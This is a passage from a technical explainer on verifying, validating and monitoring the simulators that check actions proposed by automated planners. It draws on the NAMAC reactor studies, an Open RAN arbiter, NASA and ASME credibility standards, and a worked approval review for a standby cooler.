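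The software should keep the original prediction even if it also runs new ones. For the 85 kW move, a simulation that restarted every minute would hardly reveal the mismatch, because the error after one minute is hard to distinguish from the thermometer's random error of 1.85 °C (one standard deviation). The error relative to the original prediction reaches 6 °C after half an hour.

A low threshold causes false alarms, and a high one causes delay. In the table, the thermometer gives one reading a minute with independent errors. The equipment starts at 60 °C and passes its 110 °C limit after about 75 minutes. The false-alarm column gives the chance that thermometer noise would cross the threshold at least once in two hours if the simulator were exact.

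| Threshold | Chance of a false alarm | Simulator's error reaches the threshold after | Time left before 110 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 °C | 94% | 15 min | 60 min |
| 5.55 °C | 15% | 27 min | 49 min |
| 7.4 °C | 0.4% | 46 min | 29 min |
| 9.25 °C | 0.003% | 116 min | none |

The right threshold depends on how long the fallback takes. If the old cooler needs 35 minutes to take the load back, an alarm at 7.4 °C can come too late, while one at 5.55 °C leaves about 14 minutes for operators to decide. If the only fallback is to cut the load to 82 kW, no threshold helps, because this cooler can't handle that load either.

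Averaging readings can both speed up detection and reduce false alarms. The mean of the last ten readings has a standard deviation of 0.59 °C, so a threshold of three standard deviations is 1.8 °C. The simulator's average error reaches this threshold after about 11 minutes, and the chance of a false alarm is no more than 15%. Averaging works here because the thermometer's errors are independent and the mismatch lasts.

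But such a sensitive monitor would also stop harmless actions. With a coefficient of 0.97, the equipment would settle at a safe 107.6 °C, yet the final residual of 2.6 °C would set off the alarm. Engineers can avoid this by projecting the residual forward. After ten minutes, a wrong coefficient has produced only 28% of its eventual error, so an average residual of 2.7 °C at that point implies a final temperature of 114.4 °C, while 0.7 °C implies about 107.6 °C. The projection also magnifies noise, so an estimate of the final temperature from a single reading at ten minutes would have an error of about 6.5 °C.

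### The NAMAC reactor study

*Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) describes NAMAC, a system for nuclear reactors that combines planning, prediction and monitoring. NAMAC recommends actions to operators and then checks whether the reactor responds as predicted. The team tested it on a model of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho that closed in 1994.

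Two pumps push liquid sodium through the core. In the test, one pump loses half its speed over 50 seconds, and the centre of the fuel must stay below 685 °C. NAMAC works through four steps:

1. **Diagnosis.** No sensor measures the temperature at the centre of the fuel, so a neural network estimates it from sodium temperatures at three places.
2. **List of strategies.** A program lists possible speeds for the healthy pump and the fuel temperatures at which it could start to speed up.
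3. **Prediction.** Another neural network predicts the highest fuel temperature that each option would produce.
4. **Ranking.** The program subtracts each predicted maximum from 685 °C and recommends the option with the largest margin. If no option stays below the limit, it recommends a scram, which is an emergency shutdown.

Ten seconds after the fault began, NAMAC recommended immediately raising the healthy pump to 150% of its normal speed. It predicted that the fuel would peak at 664.1 °C, a margin of 20.9 °C, but the fuel peaked at 655.5 °C. Without any action, the fuel reached 698.8 °C about 54 seconds after the fault began.

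The "reactor" in this test was a simulation run in GOTHIC, the program that had also produced the 1,024 runs used to train the neural networks. Lin and colleagues chose this arrangement to isolate the networks' errors, so the 8.6 °C difference between the predicted and actual peaks measures how well the networks imitate GOTHIC and excludes any error GOTHIC would make in modeling a real reactor. They also assumed negligible sensor error and paused the simulated reactor while NAMAC worked.

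The acceptance criterion for the networks allowed a typical error of up to 30 °C, which is more than the predicted margin. In the successful run, the diagnosis was wrong by as much as 13 °C.

Lin and colleagues varied how fast the pump slowed and compared NAMAC's predictions with the simulated outcomes. When the pump slowed at the rate used in training, the false-acceptance and correct-rejection rates were both zero. These two rates would have added up to 100% if any outcome had been unsafe, so those trials contained no unsafe outcomes and could not test whether NAMAC would detect one.

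When the pump lost speed up to ten times faster than in training, NAMAC predicted a safe outcome in at least 40% of the cases that turned out unsafe. When the pump failed more slowly than in training, NAMAC wrongly rejected about 10% of the cases that turned out safe.

### The discrepancy checker

Once the recommended action is under way, NAMAC's monitor, a discrepancy checker, compares the estimated fuel temperature with the predicted one and recommends a scram if the gap is too large. Lin and colleagues expected it to catch the false acceptances, but they had switched it off for those trials, so the results do not show how many it would have caught or how quickly.

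*Development of A Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System for Advanced Reactors* (Lin, 2022) gives a more specific rule. The checker first acts 40 seconds after the fault begins and then every 50 seconds. It orders a scram only if the fuel temperature exceeds the predicted maximum by more than a set limit. In the 2020 run, any limit above 20.9 °C would have let the fuel pass 685 °C before an alarm. The rule ignores temperatures much lower than predicted, which avoids unnecessary shutdowns, but an error that large is still evidence that the model is wrong.

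*Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2021) presents a refined version. Its networks can use the reactor's recent history and predict the whole course of the fuel temperature and core power, which gives the checker more to compare. The ranking also includes power output and pump wear. For each of the three quantities, a plan scores 5 points per second in the best range, 1 in an acceptable range and −10 in a bad one.

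This scoring can favour an unsafe plan. With equal weights, a plan that exceeds 685 °C for 20 seconds but otherwise earns full points outscores one that keeps the fuel and pump in their best ranges but runs at 85% power throughout. The ranking therefore needs a separate rule that excludes any plan predicted to exceed the temperature limit.

The refined checker calculates the root-mean-square error of each predicted trajectory and divides it by the starting value. It triggers a scram if the result for temperature or power exceeds 10%. In the main demonstration, both errors stayed below 1% and the reactor kept running.

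Lin and colleagues chose the 10% limit for demonstration, and it is too loose to protect the fuel. The fuel normally runs at about 600 °C, so 10% allows a typical error of 60 °C. A plan with a predicted peak of 664 °C could take the fuel well past 685 °C without an alarm. A percentage of a Celsius temperature is also arbitrary, since 10% of the same temperature in kelvins would allow an error of 87 degrees. For a real system, Lin and colleagues recommend a formal argument that the checker is trustworthy, supported by analyses of uncertainty and software reliability.

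The temperature error exceeded the 10% limit in three of 46 different simulated pump failures, and all three involved a rapid and complete loss of pump torque. The timing of the checks also matters. In the main demonstration, the first check came about 90 seconds after the fault, but the unprotected fuel in the 2020 run had passed its limit within 54 seconds.

Another weakness is that the predicted and estimated fuel temperatures both come from networks trained on GOTHIC. If GOTHIC models the relationship between fuel and sodium temperature incorrectly, both values can share the error, which would keep the residual small. The comparison of core power is more independent because sensors measure power directly.

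### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A discrepancy checker cannot detect a mismatch until there is an outcome to compare with the prediction. Wang, Dinh and Lin (2023), in *Data coverage assessment on neural network based digital twins*, developed an earlier warning, which flags conditions not covered by the training data of NAMAC's diagnosis network.

One version trains several networks on the same data and treats disagreement among them as the warning, as some planners do with learned simulators. The software measures the disagreement as

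variance = average of (each network's prediction)² − (average prediction)².

If three networks estimate the fuel temperature at 649, 650 and 651 °C, the standard deviation is 0.8 °C, compared with 8.2 °C for estimates of 640, 650 and 660 °C. Engineers choose the threshold by trying the method on data they know to be inside or outside the training range. Wang and colleagues report that the method can detect unfamiliar data, provided engineers choose a suitable measure of uncertainty and threshold. They warn that a measure that needs less computation, which switches off random parts of a single network, may considerably underestimate the uncertainty.

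An accident outside the training range can still produce data that resemble the training data. Lin's slides compare two tests on such accidents, each with a training error of 0.01. The error rose to 43.03 when the data points also lay outside the training data, but to 0.08 when they resembled it. A coverage check should therefore examine the sensor data, because a list of the accidents used in training can be misleading.

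A coverage check cannot replace the discrepancy checker, because networks trained on GOTHIC can all agree on the same error.

### An arbiter for mobile networks

*Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that decides whether to keep following a digital twin. In the paper's example, two programs in a mobile-phone network request different transmit power levels for the same mast, one to save energy and the other to improve coverage. The twin scores 21 possible settings by predicted data throughput minus a penalty for power use, and an arbiter normally applies the setting with the highest score.

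After each step, the arbiter calculates the size e of the difference between the predicted and actual scores. It then updates a moving average:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × e

Almohammedi and colleagues set β to 0.7, so the latest error makes up 30% of the running average. When the average reaches a threshold, the arbiter stops following the twin and returns to the setting that has scored highest so far on the live network.

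A larger β smooths out more noise but delays detection. The formula for the delay gives the following number of steps to detect a constant error when the average starts at zero and the threshold is 1.

| Constant error | β = 0.7 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | never | never |
| 1.1 | 7 | 23 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

The average ignores the sign of each error, so random errors above and below zero do not cancel. Even an exact twin would have an average error of about 0.8 if the measurements had a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging signed residuals, as in the ten-reading monitor for the cooler, avoids this.

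In the trials, the twin used the wrong value for the transmit power of neighbouring masts. When the error was 10 decibels, a factor of ten, a system that always relied on the twin scored on average 11.19 points below the best possible setting. With the arbiter, the loss was 0.55 points. Throughput was about 64 megabits per second with the arbiter and 53 without it. These figures are for an operator who puts little weight on saving energy. With more weight on energy saving, the twin's error happened to push the power towards a good setting, and the arbiter brought little benefit.

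The live network was another simulation, identical to the twin except for the neighbouring masts' power. Almohammedi and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the best results on the runs they used for evaluation, so results might be worse on a new network. The twin was accurate for the first ten steps of every run, which gave the arbiter a good setting to fall back on.

That fallback would be less reliable in a plant whose condition changes, because the arbiter keeps the highest score it has ever recorded, however old. A load that the equipment handled last month with a clean cooler may overheat it if the cooler is now dirty. Almohammedi and colleagues assume that the best setting changes slowly and suggest discounting old results if it changes quickly.

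The arbiter can also return to the simulator too soon, because it measures the simulator's error only at the setting in use. For the standby cooler, the simulator is wrong by 9.4 °C at 85 kW but by only 5.6 °C at 50 kW. With a threshold of 6 °C, the arbiter would reject the simulator at 85 kW and fall back to 50 kW. The average error would then drop below the threshold, and the arbiter would switch back to the simulator and return the load to 85 kW. To prevent this cycle, engineers can require a new test near the rejected load before the arbiter switches back.

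### Disturbance, wrong model or faulty sensor

Different causes can produce the same large residual, but more measurements can distinguish a wrong parameter from a disturbance or a faulty instrument. Each cause in the table would produce the same final reading of 114.4 °C on the cooler's main thermometer, with a meter showing 85 kW.

| Cause | Incoming water | Heat carried away by the water | Second thermometer on the equipment |
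|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient is 0.90 | 20 °C | 85 kW | 114.4 °C |
| Cooling water is too warm | 29.4 °C | 85 kW | 114.4 °C |
| Load meter reads 10% low | 20 °C | 94.4 kW | 114.4 °C |
| Main thermometer reads 9.4 °C high | 20 °C | 85 kW | 105.0 °C |

Operators do not need to identify the exact cause before they act. In the first three cases, the equipment really is too hot, and reducing the load would cool it. The cause matters more later, when engineers decide whether to change the coefficient, correct the water temperature or repair an instrument.

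According to AIwire (2024), PRO-AID, a diagnostic program from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, simulates how each component should normally behave and converts any mismatch with its actual behavior into probabilities for different faults. A language model then explains the diagnosis to operators, while a rule-based program filters the information passing between PRO-AID and the language model. The system correctly diagnosed faulty sensors at a physical test facility for liquid-metal equipment, so the evidence for it is not limited to simulation.

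*Using Generative AI to implement the discrepancy checker* (Athe, Dinh and Lin, 2024) brings generative AI into NAMAC's own monitor. A language model might help explain an alarm or find the relevant procedure. But ordinary code can subtract two temperatures and compare the result with a limit, and it gives the same answer every time. Letting that code trigger the shutdown is therefore safer, because a slow or mistaken explanation from the language model cannot then delay the shutdown.

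### Correcting the simulator during operation

Once the equipment is safe, engineers have to decide whether to correct the simulator, since noise alone may have caused the alarm. This is a sequential decision, like those a planner faces. At each step, the software can keep the current simulator, collect more data or put resources into correcting it, and the best choice depends on the probability that the simulator has become wrong.

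Suppose fouling has a 1% chance each day of making the cooler's simulator seriously wrong. A daily test raises an alarm on 10% of days when the simulator is sound and on 60% of days when it is wrong. If the simulator was sound yesterday, one alarm today raises the probability that it is wrong from 1% to 6%. A second alarm the next day raises it to 30%, and a third the day after raises it to 73%.

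A plant that can recalibrate easily might do so after the second alarm. If recalibration means stopping production, it may be better to wait for the third and require a wider safety margin in the meantime. The calculation assumes that the daily errors are independent. If one faulty thermometer caused all three alarms, the second and third would add little evidence that the cooler had changed.

Automatic correction is most dangerous when a sensor fails slowly. Suppose the cooler carries 60 kW and its simulator starts with the correct coefficient of 0.90. The cooler's thermometer then drifts, reading 1 °C lower each week, and the software refits the coefficient weekly. Each new residual is only about 1 °C, so nothing looks wrong. After ten weeks, the thermometer shows 76.7 °C although the equipment is at 86.7 °C, and the fitted coefficient has risen to 1.06.

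The planner now proposes raising the load to 85 kW. The simulator predicts 100.3 °C, and the check accepts the move. The equipment settles at 114.4 °C, but the thermometer shows 104.4 °C. The residual is 4.2 °C, below the single-reading threshold of 5.55 °C. An averaging monitor would raise an alarm, but an operator who saw 104.4 °C would have little reason to think the equipment was already over its limit.

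NAMAC depends on its sensors in a similar way. Its diagnosis network supplies both the planner and the discrepancy checker, so a failed sensor can cause errors in both. In the 2020 study, the network was most sensitive to failures of the temperature sensor in the high-pressure plenum, a chamber through which sodium enters the core.

Engineers can reduce the risk by keeping an unchanged copy of the simulator alongside the corrected one. After ten weeks of drift, the copy would still predict 86.7 °C at 60 kW, and the residual of −10 °C would be obvious. They can also limit how far the software may change a parameter without approval. In this example, the direction of the change is also suspicious, because fouling can only lower a cooler's coefficient. A reading from a second thermometer would then show that the first had drifted and the cooler was unchanged.

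## Judging whether a simulator is credible for its use

Monitoring can stop an accepted action that goes wrong, but a reviewer must first decide whether the plant may rely on the simulation check. The reviewer needs to know whether the program solves its equations correctly (verification) and whether those equations describe the real system well enough (validation).

### Verification before validation

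NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) divides verification and validation into two parts each. Code verification tests whether the program contains everything in its design and nothing more. Solution verification looks for numerical errors, and engineers repeat it each time they use the simulator. Conceptual validation examines the design before anyone builds the program, and empirical validation compares the program's results with measurements.

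Solution verification can find numerical errors in a simulator without temperature measurements from the real equipment. Suppose the standby cooler's simulator calculates heating in ten-minute steps, each closing a third of the remaining gap to the steady-state temperature. With a load of 85 kW, a coefficient of 1.00 and a starting temperature of 60 °C, it predicts 91.7 °C after half an hour. One-minute steps give 88.7 °C, and the exact solution is 88.4 °C.

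The real equipment reaches 94.4 °C, because the true coefficient is 0.90. The version with ten-minute steps comes closer to this temperature only because its numerical error partly cancels the effect of the wrong coefficient. A reviewer who compared both versions with this one measurement would choose the worse program. The advantage disappears as the equipment settles, because both versions end at 105 °C and the equipment at 114.4 °C. Engineers should therefore verify a simulator before they validate it.

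### Credibility for a stated use

Mertens and Denil cite a definition from the Society for Computer Simulation, under which a model is valid only for a certain range of conditions, a certain accuracy and a certain purpose. If the conditions or the purpose change, engineers have to validate the model again.

A certificate of validation for a simulator is of little use to a reviewer unless it specifies the loads and the temperature limit. With a coefficient of 1.00, the cooler's simulator predicts 80 °C at 60 kW, but the equipment actually settles at 86.7 °C. The check is right to accept this load if the equipment's limit is 110 °C, but wrong if the limit is 85 °C.

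Under NASA's standard, developers record the permissible uses of a simulator, and each proposed use is compared with that record. Results from outside the permitted or validated range must carry a warning that states which limit was exceeded, by how much, and with what likely consequences. In an automatic check, the action might go ahead before anyone reads the warning, so the software should treat the warning as a rejection.

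### Matching the evidence to the risk

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a widely used standard for medical devices, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40. The 2018 edition is still current, although ASME (2026) now lists it as VVUQ 40. The standard covers physics-based models and calls for evidence in proportion to how much a decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.

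The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes the same approach in its final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Pathmanathan (2024), presenting the guidance for the agency, sets out nine steps. A manufacturer first states a specific question ("Is the device safe?" is too broad), the model's part in answering it, and the risk of a wrong answer. The manufacturer then plans what evidence to gather, sets a target for each factor, and argues in advance that the expected results would be enough. The last three steps are to carry out the plan, judge the actual results and write a report.

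The guidance recognises eight kinds of evidence, including code verification, calibration, laboratory tests and tests in living subjects. For a laboratory test, one factor is the number of samples, which can range from one to a statistically relevant number. The guidance does not specify how much credibility is enough, so the manufacturer chooses the target according to the risk. The guidance also excludes standalone machine-learning models, so it would cover the physical equations in a hybrid simulator but not a surrogate made only of a neural network.

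Pathmanathan's examples include device software that takes in a patient's data and simulates that patient. This is close to a live simulation check, because the software will run on cases no reviewer has seen. But the nine steps prepare evidence for a regulatory submission, and none deals with a planner that keeps trying proposals until one passes.

NASA's standard applies to simulations of all kinds. The current version, NASA-STD-7009B (March 2024), uses five-point scales to rate the simulator's influence on a decision and the consequences of a mistake. For the untested standby cooler, engineers have plenty of data on similar units but none on this one, which puts the influence at level four. Major equipment damage is also a level-four consequence, so the simulator is a clear candidate for the full standard. If the plant carries out every accepted action automatically, the simulator's verdict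 is the only information behind the decision, and a cautious reviewer would rate the influence at five. Even a moderate consequence would then warrant the full standard.

Engineers grade the simulator from 0 to 4 on eleven factors. Five concern its development: the source of its data, verification, validation, technical review, and management. The other six concern a particular use and include the source of the inputs, the uncertainty, and how much small changes in the inputs affect the result. Engineers should not combine the grades, so good records cannot make up for missing validation. The table shows the grades for validation.

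| Level | Evidence required | What this would mean for the cooler |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient | no documented case for the formula |
| 1 | The design suits the problem | the formula includes the quantities that matter |
| 2 | Results agree with a similar system | tests on other coolers of the same type |
| 3 | Results agree with the real system in a representative environment, over much of its range | tests of this cooler on a test rig |
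| 4 | All results agree with the real system in its operating environment, over its full range | tests of this cooler in the plant, at every kind of load it will carry |

NASA requires no particular level. Each project sets its own thresholds and reports any shortfall to the people who make the decision.

For a prediction to agree with a measurement, their uncertainty ranges must at least overlap. For the untested cooler at 60 kW, coefficients within two standard deviations of 1.00 give predictions of 74.5 to 86.7 °C. A reading of 86.7 °C from the thermometer with a 1.85 °C error gives a range of 83.0 to 90.4 °C. The simulator meets this minimum because the ranges overlap, even though it would wrongly accept the 85 kW move. The project has to record its own acceptance criteria, and for a simulation check these should depend on the safety margin.

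In its handbook for the standard, NASA (2026) adds that engineers should test AI models on data that are independent of the training data and include abnormal conditions. The handbook notes that models in flight and ground software must also meet NASA's software engineering rules. Meeting one set of rules does not guarantee meeting the other. The standard's reporting rules are still written for a decision maker who reads the caveats, so engineers have to turn those caveats into acceptance rules before a live check.

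The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 lets manufacturers of automated vehicles use virtual tests as part of the evidence for type approval if they show that their simulation tools are credible. Approving a vehicle type before sale is a different task from approving each manoeuvre on the road.

### The digital twin of UK airspace

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to a digital twin for air traffic control. The twin represents the airspace above 19,500 feet managed by the London Area Control Centre. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, built the twin to train and test AI controllers. It predicts what would happen if aircraft were given a set of instructions, just as a simulation check predicts what would happen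 if a plan were carried out.

The framework is an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a main claim to its evidence. The main claim is that the twin has "sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses". Eleven narrower claims, in four groups, support it.

| Part of the twin | Main comparison | One of the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | real world | the data are relevant and complete enough |
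| Virtual environment | data from the pipeline | it replays past flights accurately |
| Trajectory predictor | replayed flights | its stated uncertainty is realistic |
| Connection to AI agents | messages sent and received | information reaches the agents intact and in time |

This arrangement helps engineers locate an error, but each group relies on the ones before it. In the recorded data, for example, the instruction "descend when ready" often appears as "descend now". If nobody corrected this, the replayed aircraft would respond to the wrong instruction, and a comparison between prediction and replay could miss the error. Keane and colleagues use radar data to measure how long pilots waited, then relabel the instructions.

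Accuracy here means how closely the twin matches measured data. Fidelity means how realistically it represents the airspace, which depends on whether the relevant parts are present, are detailed enough, and behave plausibly. The twin cannot yet represent holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly at or above a certain speed as one to fly at exactly that speed. It could still be very accurate on test flights that involve neither. Similarly, the cooler's formula can match every test below 80 kW and still omit the valve that saturates above that load.

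The most detailed evidence comes from Keane and colleagues, who compared simulated descents of Boeing 737-800s with real ones kept out of the training data. The Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of descent time was 31.8 seconds, which is the average amount by which the times in one distribution must shift to match the other. The shares of simulated and real aircraft that had finished descending by a given time differed by up to about 16 percentage points.

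Keane and colleagues judge these figures by whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions of the model improve on old ones, but they set no pass mark. This is reasonable during development, but it gives a reviewer no basis for approving or refusing a simulator. Matching distributions are also weak evidence that the simulator predicts individual flights correctly. If half of all descents take 15 minutes and half take 20, a simulator that swaps the two groups reproduces the distribution perfectly and is wrong by five minutes on every flight. The framework therefore also calls for tests on individual flights, such as whether the predicted 95% ranges contain the real values 95% of the time.

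The minimum requirement for the twin's average predictions is clearer. They must be more accurate than those of the industry's standard model, and engineers must show this separately for each type of aircraft and manoeuvre.

Keane and colleagues say they have not yet assured the twin, even for training. The framework lists the evidence they still have to produce, which covers accuracy and fidelity but not safety. Operational use would require stricter thresholds, a search for failure modes, and measures of extreme error instead of average error. They also doubt that engineers can always assure a twin separately from the AI agents that use it, because the two together may behave in ways that testing each alone would not reveal.

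With live data, engineers can check a prediction only after the aircraft has flown, so validation always lags behind use. According to Keane and colleagues, learning during operation is incompatible with current certification under European and US aviation guidance. The twin could at least warn its agents when conditions fall outside the range it was built for, or when its data are too old.

### Rare conditions without data

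A reviewer may object that no procedure can validate a simulator for rare emergencies, when a planner would be most useful. If a dangerous condition occurs once a year, the plant needs 59 years to collect enough cases for the 59-run rule. Ordinary data are a poor substitute, since NAMAC missed warnings when a simulated pump failed faster than in training.

One response is to generate the missing cases. Keane and colleagues use language models to create traffic scenarios that are rare in the records, and plan to add events such as storms. In their benchmarks for traffic without conflicts, GPT-5 met every specification after receiving feedback on its mistakes. Such scenarios can be used to test how an AI controller reacts to a storm, but not whether real aircraft would behave as predicted in one, because the digital twin itself supplies the aircraft's behaviour.

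Evidence from other systems is more useful for testing the simulator. NASA accepts comparisons with a similar system, or with a more detailed simulator that has itself received the required grade. ASME publishes a standard for nuclear engineers on scaling, which means estimating how differences between a test facility and a real plant affect the results. These tests can provide evidence for the simulator's equations under severe conditions, but they can miss effects that appear only at full size or only when several faults occur together.

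The reviewer can also narrow the approved use, so that the check rejects any action outside the tested conditions and a prepared fallback takes over. This is the safest option when the fallback works in an emergency, but it blocks some actions that would have helped. Where no safe fallback exists, operators may still have to compare options with an unvalidated simulator. They should then receive its prediction as advice with a warning, because indirect evidence is too weak to justify automatic acceptance.

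### A review of the standby cooler

Suppose the plant asks for permission to let the check accept loads of up to 85 kW automatically. The reviewer works through eight points.

1. **Intended use.** The check covers steady loads on this cooler only, for equipment with a limit of 110 °C. It simulates five hours, by which time the equipment has settled.
2. **Validity region.** Engineers have tested the cooler at loads up to 75 kW, with cooling water between 18 and 22 °C. The software must reject anything outside that region before it runs the simulator.
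3. **Independent data.** The engineers fitted the coefficient, 0.90, to tests at 20, 40 and 60 kW. They kept back the 75 kW test, for which the simulator predicted 103.3 °C and the thermometer showed 104.1 °C. They also calculated the heat in that test from the flow and warming of the water, so a fault in the heat meter could not affect both the fit and the test.
4. **Parameter record.** The log names the meter, its last calibration and the simulator's version. A separate program sets the coefficient, and the planner cannot change it.
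5. **Error bound.** In 59 supervised trials, the equipment was never more than 3 °C hotter than predicted. By the 59-run rule, this bound covers at least 95% of similar cases, with 95% confidence. The check therefore accepts a load only if the predicted temperature is at most 107 °C.
6. **The planner's search.** Each of those trials used the final proposal from a complete search. The planner may try three proposals against the simulator, including any it never submits.
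7. **Monitoring.** The software compares the original prediction with a second thermometer that played no part in the calibration. If the difference grows too large, it removes the whole load. Engineers have tested this fallback at 75 kW.
8. **Cancellation.** The approval lists the events that end it, and the software rejects every proposal until someone has dealt with them.

On this evidence, the reviewer can approve the check for loads up to 75 kW and should refuse it for 85 kW. The error bound alone would allow 78.3 kW with cooling water at 20 °C, but nobody has tested the cooler above 75 kW. If the plant needs the extra capacity, engineers can extend the tests in small steps.

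The last point is easy to neglect because an approval can look permanent even though the cooler keeps changing. NASA requires a simulator's instructions to include obsolescence criteria, which describe changes to the real system that would make the simulator invalid. The cooler's criteria could look like this:

| Event | What may have changed | Condition for renewing approval |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update to the valve controller | flow of cooling water | compare settings and repeat the load tests |
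| Repair of the heat meter | the coefficient fitted with it | recalibrate and test on new data |
| Cleaning, or signs of fouling | heat transfer | recalibrate and test on new data |
| New version of the planner | the kind of proposals that reach the check | repeat the 59 trials |
| Monitoring alarm | not yet known | find the cause and correct it |
| Connection to different equipment | the temperature limit and the response time | review the new use from the start |

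Suppose an update resets the cooler's valve controller to factory values, the risk NERC raised for power plants in its alert. Water flow falls, and the coefficient drops to 0.80. The simulator still predicts 103.3 °C at 75 kW and accepts the load, but the equipment would settle at 113.8 °C. Engineers should therefore begin the new tests at a lower load. At 60 kW, the equipment would settle at 95.0 °C, not the predicted 86.7 °C, and the difference would reveal the change while the temperature is well below the limit.

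The software can detect a firmware change itself if it stores the firmware version with the approval and compares it with the installed version before every check. It cannot detect an unrecorded repair, so the maintenance procedure must require technicians to report any work on the cooler or its instruments before the planner may use the cooler again.
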